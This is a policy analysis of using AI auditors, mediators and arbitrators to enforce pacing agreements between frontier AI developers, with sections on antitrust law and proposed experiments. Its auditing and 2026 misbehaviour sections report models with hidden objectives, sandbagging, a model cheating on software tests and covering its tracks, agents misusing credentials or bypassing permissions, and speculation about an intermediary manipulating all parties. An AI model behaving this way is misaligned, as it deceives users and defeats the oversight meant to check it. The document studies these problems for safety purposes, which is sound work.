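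A neutral host could let both sides' experts inspect a closed model on the host's premises and limit the number of questions they ask. That would make both rehearsal and finding bias harder. A limit of 20 questions, for instance, would rule out the earlier example's test of 200 disputes. An open model may not be neutral. DeepSeek publishes its models but also competes with American developers, so it might gain from a bad deal between two of them.

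A and B could **train a model together** and require both to approve every change to the data. This would give them the best knowledge of the model's origins, but they would have to share training methods that each wants to keep secret, and pay for a model that might lag behind their own. Starting from an existing open-weight model would be cheaper, but then neither side would have observed most of its training.

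**A panel of models from different makers.** Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers so that staff can use one system to check another's work. A panel of intermediaries would apply the same idea, but its members may be less independent than they seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

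On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. The majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*φ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel provides the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to at most 2.6.

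Kohli measured shared mistakes on short language exercises, not bias toward a model's maker. A panel may therefore do little to correct mistakes in reading the evidence but still protect the parties against one corrupt model, because there is no obvious reason for other makers' models to share its bias. This protection is limited when the makers are also the parties. On a panel with one model from A, one from B and one from a third company, A's and B's models might each favor their maker, which would leave the third company's model to decide every dispute.

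A neutral public body could run the model, control access to it and hear complaints. This would reduce the risk that a party tampered with the model after delivery. But unless the body could afford to train its own model, it would have to use one from the same suppliers. American and Chinese developers would also struggle to find a host that neither government could influence.

The best choice depends on what the intermediary has to do. Checking whether meter readings exceed a limit does not require a frontier model, and ordinary software may be enough. An older open-weight model could handle simple documents if the parties restricted the format, which would leave less room for hostile inputs. The supplier problem is most serious when the intermediary has to decide whether a run was really safety research, because that judgement may need the most capable models. It also gives each side the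 most freedom to present misleading evidence. For that task, a panel of models under a neutral host looks like the most defensible option, with people deciding when the models disagree.

### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Before using any model, the parties could hire experts to check it for hidden aims. Researchers have tested this approach by planting a secret behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 study led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic, four teams examined a model that the researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to conceal that aim. Three of the teams found it, which is promising, but the result concerns only one model.

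Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. Two of the behaviours resemble what a developer might fear in a mediator. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

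The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times with each set of tools.

| Condition | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best additional tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Hardest quarter of the models, average across tools | 22.2% |

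The best tool used a second model to write many different openings for the model under test to complete. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic through chat alone, but with a tool that made the model write messages as if it were the user, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This worked because the model kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic. On the hardest models, however, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

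These results complicate the advice of Banerjee and Aarne, who consider tests of a model's answers inadequate against hidden loyalties and prefer to examine its internals as well. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did slightly worse than plain chat on the hardest ones. The best tools needed no access to the internals, but they had to run the model in ways an ordinary chat window does not allow. Developers checking an intermediary would therefore benefit from both access to its internals and the ability to run it in these other ways.

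A real audit might succeed more or less often than this test did. Haiku is a small model, and a stronger auditor might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the results do not show how often the auditor would wrongly accuse an honest model.

A clean audit would therefore offer only modest reassurance. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model secretly favours A. If an auditor that detects 58 per cent of such models finds nothing, B's estimate should fall to about 4.5 per cent. If the auditor detects only 22 per cent, the estimate should fall to 8 per cent. Both figures assume that the auditor never accuses an honest model.

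*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested for false accusations. One team prepared five models, and another had to identify those that were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability in some tests. An AI auditor that deliberately overlooked one developer's violations would be doing something similar.

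Two of the five models were sandbagging. After up to 160 hours, the auditing team had caught one of them, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to retrain the models, it caught the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get right on average. One team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. The opposing team had also designed the honest models to look suspicious, but a developer that wanted to discredit a neutral intermediary might do much the same.

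Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored every sandbagging model to full performance. This method needs a task with a known right answer, such as a mathematics problem. It would be harder to use on a mediator because the parties may not agree on what a fair proposal would have been.

### Misbehaviour in 2026

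Developers also have reason to distrust models that nobody has tampered with. In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle, measured by the time the task takes a person, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

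An intermediary that cheated on a fairness test could get an excellent score without being fair. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. A rival that relied on an outside evaluation of OpenAI's model would want to know what such a review had changed.

Other models have gone beyond their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three coding agents for three kinds of overreach. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's login details, GPT-5.6 Terra to get round file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat a question about a problem as an instruction. A mediator with the last fault might be dangerous if it could act on its own. For example, if a developer asked what would happen if it withdrew from the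 deal, the mediator might begin the withdrawal.

Capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and adjust their behaviour, which weakens most audits. Lim and Neo also address this problem, by starting each test with part of a real coding session and having an AI system continue it. A judge comparing 90 tests with the sessions they came from could not reliably tell which was real, and the models mentioned being tested no more often in the tests than in the real sessions. Developers could test an intermediary the same way, but nobody has records of real pacing negotiations between developers. They might have to start from commercial disputes, which a model could learn to distinguish from pacing negotiations.

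This evidence shows that a developer cannot infer good conduct from a model's ability or from its record in tests that are obviously tests. All of it comes from software work, so it does not establish how often a mediator or arbitrator would misbehave.

### A lever over everyone

In an online discussion of Forethought's sketches, a reader objected that an AI system placed between all the parties could become a powerful means of controlling them, because it would know their secrets, shape their deals and settle their disputes. Someone who secretly manipulated the system could influence every party at once, and so could the system itself if it had aims of its own.

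A Forethought author agreed that the concern was significant, but was more worried for now about people manipulating the system. The author thought that many coordination tools could work with models not much stronger than today's, while models would need to be significantly more capable to scheme effectively. Developers could also run older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigate any cases where their conclusions differ.

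The reply is reasonable for simple tasks, where an old model can understand the evidence. On harder tasks, the old model will often disagree because it has missed something, and reviewers could have to examine many harmless disagreements to find a suspicious one. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a capable, misaligned system might easily enlist weaker, more obedient ones. The cheating that METR found is also a reason not to assume that present models are far from being able to deceive their users, although cheating on a test is very different from a sustained plan to control a negotiation. The author conceded that serious misalignment would be a problem if nobody was watching for it.

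### Partial safeguards

Developers could limit the damage a dishonest intermediary can do, even if they cannot prove that it is honest. If an auditor may answer only "yes" or "no" once a month, it can send at most 4,096 different messages in a year, too few to leak B's code. But a corrupt auditor could still hide a real violation, or report a false one and restart the race.

Logs would let both sides check afterwards what the model saw and answered, and would make the record harder to alter. The public log might contain only hashes of the files, to protect secrets, so someone with permission to see the originals would still have to read them. A log also cannot show that a decision was fair.

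Forethought's sketch of an AI arbitrator lets parties appeal. A party could pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger fee for human auditors, and could ultimately go to court. But the human auditors might need to see the confidential evidence that the developers used an AI intermediary to protect. Someone must also suspect a mistake before they would appeal. If the intermediary falsely tells developer A that developer B has kept the deal, A may have no reason to appeal, and B won't want to challenge a finding in its favor.

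Forethought suggests re-examining a random sample of an arbitrator's decisions, which can be done without waiting for a complaint. This works well when there are thousands of small disputes, but a pacing deal might produce only 12 rulings a year. If reviewers re-examined three of them at random, they would have a 75 per cent chance of missing a single corrupt one. They would therefore need to check every ruling that could end the deal, including those that found no violation, without relying on the model that made the rulings.

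## What would make a deal hold, and would it be legal?

If an auditor reports that developer B has broken a pacing deal and an arbitrator confirms it, B still loses nothing unless somebody imposes a penalty. Few of the possible penalties are ready for use.

| Source of the penalty | What exists today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and escrow | Courts and escrow services, but no known pacing contract | The contract may be illegal |
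| Loss of reputation | Criticism from staff, customers and the press | Customers may prefer the faster developer |
| Withheld computing power | A few suppliers control essential equipment, but none is known to have promised to withhold it | Suppliers would lose sales |
| Regulators | Some safety rules, but no known US law that limits the pace of development | Needs new laws, which stop at the border |
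| Reciprocal withdrawal | Any developer can resume racing | May come too late |

### Where a penalty could come from

Escrow is the simplest way to make a penalty certain. Suppose developer B would earn an extra $2 billion by racing alone, and the auditor would detect half of all breaches. B must then stand to lose at least $4 billion, or cheating would still pay on average. Each developer could deposit that sum with a neutral holder, which would return it when the deal ended. A forfeited deposit should go to a charity or the public, because developer A would profit from falsely accusing B if A received the money.

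A contract without a deposit is less likely to hold. American courts generally award compensation for a breach and refuse to enforce terms meant as punishment. Compensation may not deter B if some breaches escape detection, and A would struggle to prove its losses from B's extra month of training.

Reputation takes no effort to set up. But in the *CoopEval* experiment, language models that could see each other's records cooperated far less than those that could sign contracts. Cheating in secret may also give a developer a better model that wins it customers.

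Computing power offers more leverage because so few companies supply it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips and ASML an even stronger hold on the machines that print them. Governments could also make rules that limit developers' access to the electricity and water their data centres need, as Sandra Wachter suggests in the Los Angeles Times. Suppliers have little reason to act without such rules, and some own part of their customers. Microsoft, for example, holds roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*.

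The developers can enforce a deal without an outsider if each withdraws when the other breaks it. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma arrive monthly, B gains 1 point by breaking the deal in the month before A notices, then loses 3 points in every month of racing that follows. That loss is a strong deterrent unless a one-month lead decides the race.

### Pausing when a rival's model fails a test

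*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, ties a pause to a test result instead of a date. In Felstead's summary, the scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails stops training it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
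4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what commits developers to pause. Felstead assesses how each would fare under US competition law.

| Version | What commits developers to pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, if there is no express or implied agreement |
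| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with the same auditor | Real, but with an arguable defence |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

Under the mutual auditor version, developers A, B and C each hire the same auditor to test all their frontier models. If B's model fails, the auditor tells A and C, and all three pause the agreed activities. Because A and C pause too, B does not fall behind by failing, so it has less reason to hide a bad result. If B had to pause alone, it would be the lone pacer, which scores 0.

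The scheme's drawbacks grow as more developers join. If the auditor tests five developers four times a year and wrongly fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one needless pause each year. When B fails a test, A and C also learn that B has reached a new capability, which may make a close race more dangerous. The auditor's contracts also create a duty to pause but no penalty for ignoring it.

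### Punishing only those who promised

Penalties can do harm if they discourage risks worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares punishing every unsafe developer with punishing only those that had promised to be safe. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, but unsafe work may cause a disaster that destroys the winner's gains.

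If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent. When the risk is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any pressure. Between these figures, both would do better if both worked safely, but unsafe work tends to spread as developers copy whoever earns most.

The researchers then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one developer breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, but a partner that punishes also slows itself. Developers that never committed are not punished.

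At intermediate risks, the developers that do best commit to working safely, do so with partners that also commit, race against those that refuse, and punish those that cheat. At low risks, developers that openly take risks prevail. If everyone can be punished in a way that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little, developers are too cautious at low risks. Some cheats survive if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

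The claim that caution can be excessive depends on whom a disaster harms. In the model, a disaster can take away only the winner's gains, which is why a 30 per cent risk can count as worth taking. If a disaster also harmed the public, enforced safety would be worthwhile at much lower risks.

The model's support for commitments is more useful, although the model makes them easy to enforce. It assumes that cheating is visible and that each race has two developers. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers, but they leave commitments among larger groups to future work. Developers in the model also learn by imitation over many races, which frontier developers cannot do if the first race is decisive. Finally, somebody must be able to slow down a developer that cheats, which in practice would probably require a court order or control over its computing power.

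### Paying auditors who find nothing

A penalty also depends on an auditor that looks hard for violations. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a government that wants good auditors but cannot tell them from bad ones. A good auditor loses 1 unit of money on better tools and catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies, while a bad one breaks even and catches none. Companies know which kind they face before they decide how to behave.

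Suppose the government pays an auditor 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Companies that face a good auditor behave well, so the auditor catches none and loses the 1 unit it spent on better tools. Auditors then stop investing in better tools, and companies go back to unsafe work.

Suppose instead that the government pays every auditor 1.2 units but takes the money back from any auditor that missed unsafe conduct. Good auditing is then more profitable, because a good auditor whose companies behave well keeps 0.2 units, while a bad auditor whose companies misbehave ends up with nothing.

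Bova calls the two schemes "adversarial" and "vigilant" incentives. The vigilant scheme requires the government to find out later what an auditor missed, which may never happen with a secret training run. The scheme also makes companies somewhat too cautious when risks are low. The simulations had 50 companies, and the benefits weakened with about 10. A pacing deal might have only three or four parties.

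An AI auditor does not need wages, but the organisation that builds and updates it needs funding. Rewarding that organisation for each violation it finds would give it little reason to keep improving the system once developers complied. It might also encourage false accusations, which are not included in the model.

### What an AI arbitrator would need from the courts

In Forethought's sketch, an AI arbitrator starts work before any dispute. It reads the contract, checks its interpretation with the parties and suggests clearer wording. For a pacing deal, it could ask the parties in advance which experiments count as exempt safety research.

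When a dispute arises, the system collects documents and logs and interviews both sides. It considers the case under legal precedent, under ordinary morality and from each party's point of view, and simulates a debate when reasonable views differ. It then explains its ruling and can release or withhold money held in escrow. If it finds that evidence is very probably fraudulent, it adds a small sanction. That might deter a dishonest trader, but it would take a much larger sanction to deter a developer with billions at stake.

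Forethought considers several parts of this unsolved. AI systems may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases, they lack a method for weighing conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, and nobody can yet verify their neutrality to the required standard. Forethought suggests having an AI arbitrator decide real cases in parallel with a human arbitrator, with only the human's ruling binding.

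Escrow lets a ruling take effect without a court, but only up to the sum deposited. To enforce anything more, such as an order to stop a training run, a court would have to accept that a program can serve as an arbitrator and that the parties knowingly agreed to obey its rulings. American courts can set aside an award for evident partiality, so the loser could object that its rival had trained the model used as the arbitrator. The judge would then need a record to review, but the parties may have chosen a sealed system to avoid creating one.

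Forethought is unsure how hard it would be to win legal recognition for such contracts. It expects parties to hesitate until courts have tested them. A pacing deal would be an awkward first test, because a court is unlikely to enforce an unlawful agreement.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

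A pacing deal looks like a limit on output. Customers would get better models later than they would under competition, just as they get fewer goods when a cartel cuts production. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save a deal that a court sees as a bare restriction of output. The law firm thinks a joint investment in safety research, with each developer setting its own timetable, would look very different.

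Developers can argue for the more lenient test. Courts have accepted that a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules, and developers could likewise say that nobody can sell safe frontier AI without shared limits. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that serve such a purpose.

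A 1978 Supreme Court case makes this harder. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected that defence. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

Even a shared safety standard can create legal trouble if companies agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

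On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and don't object to a company slowing down on its own, only to companies agreeing to do so (Huamani, 2026).

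The suit's weak point is the alleged agreement. Felstead notes that courts do not treat parallel behaviour as a violation without an agreement, and several executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything. A signed pacing deal would be proof of an agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses, so a deal written to be enforceable could be expensive.

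### Does an intermediary make the legal problem better or worse?

Separate contracts with a shared auditor do not remove the restraint, because B's failed test still stops A's work. But Felstead thinks the argument for the rule of reason would be stronger if the auditor were independent, used objective tests and had no discretion over the result. An auditor that answers only agreed questions would also keep rivals from exchanging sensitive plans, which is a separate legal danger.

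A mediator that combines everyone's secrets is in a worse legal position, as recent cases about pricing software show. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Atlantic City casino-hotels that set room rates with a program from Cendyn. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists the allegations that persuaded the judges: the hotels gave the program current, non-public data, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed its recommendations, even when this went against their individual interests.

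A confidential mediator for developers would do much the same. Each developer would tell it a private limit, knowing that the others had done the same, and then follow a common recommendation. In a prisoner's dilemma, following that recommendation would by definition be against each developer's own interest. Hiding the data from rivals might therefore be no defence.

The law is not settled. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar suit over Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. It adds that European enforcers can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

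These cases concern prices, and a court might treat safety differently. They still suggest a legally safer design, in which an auditor checks each developer's records separately against a public limit and doesn't pool information from different developers. The limit would need to be set lawfully, ideally by statute.

### The argument over an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate talks between developers or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei disagree less than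 it seems.

Officials were wary. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because together these could shield them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he was giving a personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who was heading the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work but offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The European Union's competition chief said that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

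Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar exemption for AI companies. It would cover information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. Neither the statement nor the proposal clearly covers an agreement on the pace of development.

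By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for something much broader, an exemption from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The experts in the Chamber of Commerce's November survey mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

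Guidance from the agencies would offer limited protection because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central, had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. The Justice Department can also tell a company in a "business review letter" how it is likely to respond to a particular plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs either.

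Felstead suggests amending a law that already protects joint research. Under that law, courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason. The law can also limit damages to actual losses, but it doesn't cover agreements that restrict output. He would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end after a set time and are open to review. Alaga and Schuett's scheme would fit this exception better than a general promise to slow down.

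### Tools that would also serve cartels

Cartels face the same enforcement problem as developers. Each member gains by secretly undercutting the others, and none wants to show its accounts to its rivals. A confidential auditor and an automatic fine would solve both problems. Forethought acknowledges that its tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups.

It replies that better coordination would have very large benefits, including helping the rest of society organise against such groups. It also argues that somebody will almost certainly build these tools, so careful early work can influence which versions spread and who gets them. Some versions, such as open facilitation of group decisions, have little potential for misuse.

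The last point does not help a pacing deal, which needs confidentiality. The claim about society is also doubtful, because a few conspirators with a clear common interest can adopt a new tool faster than millions of people who each lose a little. Forethought itself observes that small cliques often find it easier to act together.

The argument that the tools are coming anyway is weakest for confidential monitoring. Forethought says this may need public or charitable money because commercial incentives alone may not be enough to produce it. If so, funding it could give cartels the tool sooner. Forethought leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harm.

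Designers could reduce the danger by keeping the evidence secret but making the parties publish their terms and the auditor's questions, so that a clause about prices would be harder to hide. A regulator could also hold a sealed record that only a court could open, although the developers would then have to trust the regulator with their secrets. Neither measure would stop conspirators from running their own copy of the software.

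### How recent promises have fared

Most of the promises AI developers have made so far carry no penalty for breaking them. Anthropic pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had written the promise itself and could change it without anyone's consent, and the fear of embarrassment was not enough to stop it.

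The change shows that a unilateral pledge is a poor basis for a rival's own restraint, but not that Anthropic would break a mutual deal. A developer in an assurance game would also refuse to pause alone while rivals were close behind, and Anthropic delayed a major training run later in the year.

Other promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether they have been broken. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that the charter does not say which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. He adds that an agreement with a rival under this clause might itself break competition law.

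The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has more signatories but is no more enforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company can carry out these duties alone, so compliance would be little evidence that rivals would keep a promise to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, so the signatories have little reason to fear enforcement by his administration.

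The United States and China have agreed even less. Axios reported that after a September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The dialogue sets no limit that either side could breach. It might still help each government judge whether the other would hold back, which is what an assurance game requires.

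### Developers outside the deal

A deal among the leading developers can last for a while without the others, but not indefinitely, because a developer that stays out keeps its full speed while the parties slow down. Suppose the parties are six months ahead of an outsider and agree to work at half speed. The outsider gains half a month on them every month, so their lead is gone after a year.

In the model of Han and colleagues, developers race against a rival that refuses to commit. This gives a developer a good reason to join when there are only two, but with five it would let one outsider end the restraint of the other four. The signatories could instead ignore outsiders until they came close, but this would reward a developer for staying out.

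They could also try to pressure the outsider. If they jointly asked chipmakers not to supply it, they would risk another antitrust claim, this time for organising a boycott. A government could lawfully restrict supplies, but a rival state would see this as part of the race.

Giving outsiders a say in the rules may work better. Aidan Gomez of Cohere objected to a few companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, which compared the American plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Both complaints are about who sets the limits, so if only the leaders negotiate a deal, those they exclude may later undermine it.

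Signatories will probably want a clause that releases them if a developer outside the deal gets too close to catching up. Such a clause makes joining less risky, but the outsider will not have agreed to any audit, so the signatories would have to judge its progress from the models it releases, which may be months behind the ones in its laboratory.

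## How could the idea be tested?

Existing experiments test an AI intermediary's skills separately, mostly with people who had little reason to deceive it. The tests below start with inexpensive games and end with a small pilot between real developers. "New" marks a suggestion with no known published source.

| Test | Origin of the design | Result that would count against the idea |
|---|---|---|
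| Laboratory race game | New, adapted from Hale and Gratch | Pairs with an AI mediator hold back no more often than pairs that talk directly, or spend so much on speed beforehand that they end up worse off |
| Trials with paid attackers | New, though a planned British competition is similar | Every version that settles most cases also leaks secrets or changes its rulings under attack |
| Historical records, parallel arbitration and counterfeit records | Forethought; most of the measures are new | The system misses known deceptions, accuses honest companies or rules less consistently than people do |
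| Exercises with developers' staff | New | Staff withhold the facts the mediator needs, even about an imaginary company |
| Low-stakes pilot | New, following Forethought's general advice to start small | Planted secrets leak, or a developer quits after an unwelcome answer |

### A laboratory race

Two players each run an imaginary developer and play for real money. They score points as in the assurance game, except that a developer's progress determines what it earns when both race, from 0.5 to 1.5 points a round. Each player knows only its own progress. The game has four steps:

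1. Each player secretly decides how much of a starting budget to spend on extra progress. It already knows what kind of talks will follow.
2. The players talk, if the rules allow it. They may agree that one will pay the other for pacing, which gives both a reason to exaggerate their progress.
3. In each of eight rounds, both choose to pace or race. Without an audit, they learn the other's choices only at the end.
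4. Each player earns a bonus for correctly guessing the other's progress.

Researchers would randomly assign pairs to one of five arms: no talk, direct talk, a professional human mediator, an AI mediator, or an AI mediator with an audit. The mediators would hear from each player privately and would have to find out what each wants. In the last arm, a program would also report after every round whether the rival paced.

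The main measure is mutual restraint, the share of pairs in which both players pace in all eight rounds. Researchers would also compare the players' combined earnings and their spending before the talks, because theory predicts that direct talks can encourage a build-up. Finally, they would compare how well players guess each other's progress. More accurate guesses than in the no-talk arm would show that information had leaked, even if nobody stated a figure.

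Suppose 40 per cent of pairs hold back with direct talk and 60 per cent do with an AI mediator. With a two-sided 5 per cent test and 80 per cent power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the number of pairs needed in each arm is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.2² ≈ 97.

Five arms would therefore need 485 pairs, or 970 players. But researchers would want to make at least four comparisons: talk against no talk, a human mediator against direct talk, an AI mediator against a human one, and the audit against no audit. With a simple correction for four comparisons, they would test each at a significance level of 1.25 per cent instead of 5.

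| Rise in mutual restraint | Pairs per arm, one comparison | Pairs per arm, corrected for four |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 97 | 138 |
| 40% to 50% | 388 | 551 |

The corrected design for the larger rise would cost about $28,000 in players' earnings, at an average of $20 a player. Researchers could find faults in the rules more cheaply by having language models play first, perhaps with an adapted version of the code that Tewolde and colleagues published.

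The experiment by Hale and Gratch is the closest existing model for a race game, but the game should differ from it in two ways. Their mediators earned up to $3 extra if the parties agreed and nothing extra if one walked away. A flat fee would be better, because such a bonus would discourage mediators from ending hopeless talks, which they must be willing to do according to mediation theory. Sellers in the experiment also stated their own priorities, but they ranked them somewhat differently when asked again afterwards (a correlation of 0.58). If the researchers instead assigned each player's progress, they would know exactly what the player had to hide.

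The third change is to tell players from the start whether the mediator is a machine. Hale and Gratch told sellers only afterwards which of the other participants were AI systems. That is a good way to compare skill, but real developers would know they were dealing with a machine and might trust it less.

If the audited arm does best of the five, the audit alone might explain the result. A useful sixth arm would combine direct talk with an audit. If it did equally well, developers would need an auditor but not a mediator.

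### When one breach could win the race

Players who hold back when $20 is at stake might not do so when the prize is a lasting lead over every rival. Researchers can study part of this problem by giving a player who races alone a chance *q* of winning the whole game.

Suppose five rounds remain, the rival is pacing, and an audit would reveal any breach after one round. A player of average progress earns 4 × 5 = 20 points by continuing to pace. If it races and does not win outright, it earns 3 points now and 1 in each of the four rounds of mutual racing that follow, or 7 in total. If racing has a probability *q* of winning outright, which is worth 60 points and ends the game, the player earns an average of 60*q* + 7(1 − *q*) by racing. This exceeds 20 when *q* is above about 25 per cent.

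Researchers could set *q* at 0, 10, 25 and 40 per cent and see where restraint breaks down. They could also raise the prize from $20 to several hundred dollars. If restraint with an AI mediator broke down when *q* was only 10 per cent, that would be strong evidence against relying on such a mediator in a close race. If restraint lasted until about 25 per cent, players would be responding to the incentives much as theory predicts, and a real deal would depend on keeping the gain from a breach small.

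Neither result would show what a developer would do. A player cannot lose a company, does not answer to investors or a government, and has only minutes to plan a deception. No ethical experiment can reproduce a decisive lead in AI, so any prediction about such a lead has to extrapolate far beyond the stakes researchers measured.

### Paying people to break it

Researchers could also test how well an intermediary resists attacks by experts, which a race game with ordinary players cannot show. They could write several hundred disputes between imaginary developers, each dispute with a secret and a known correct ruling. Teams of experts would play one of the developers and earn money for extracting the other's secret or getting a wrong ruling. The attacking side should be in the right in half the cases, so that an arbitrator could not score well by always ruling against it.

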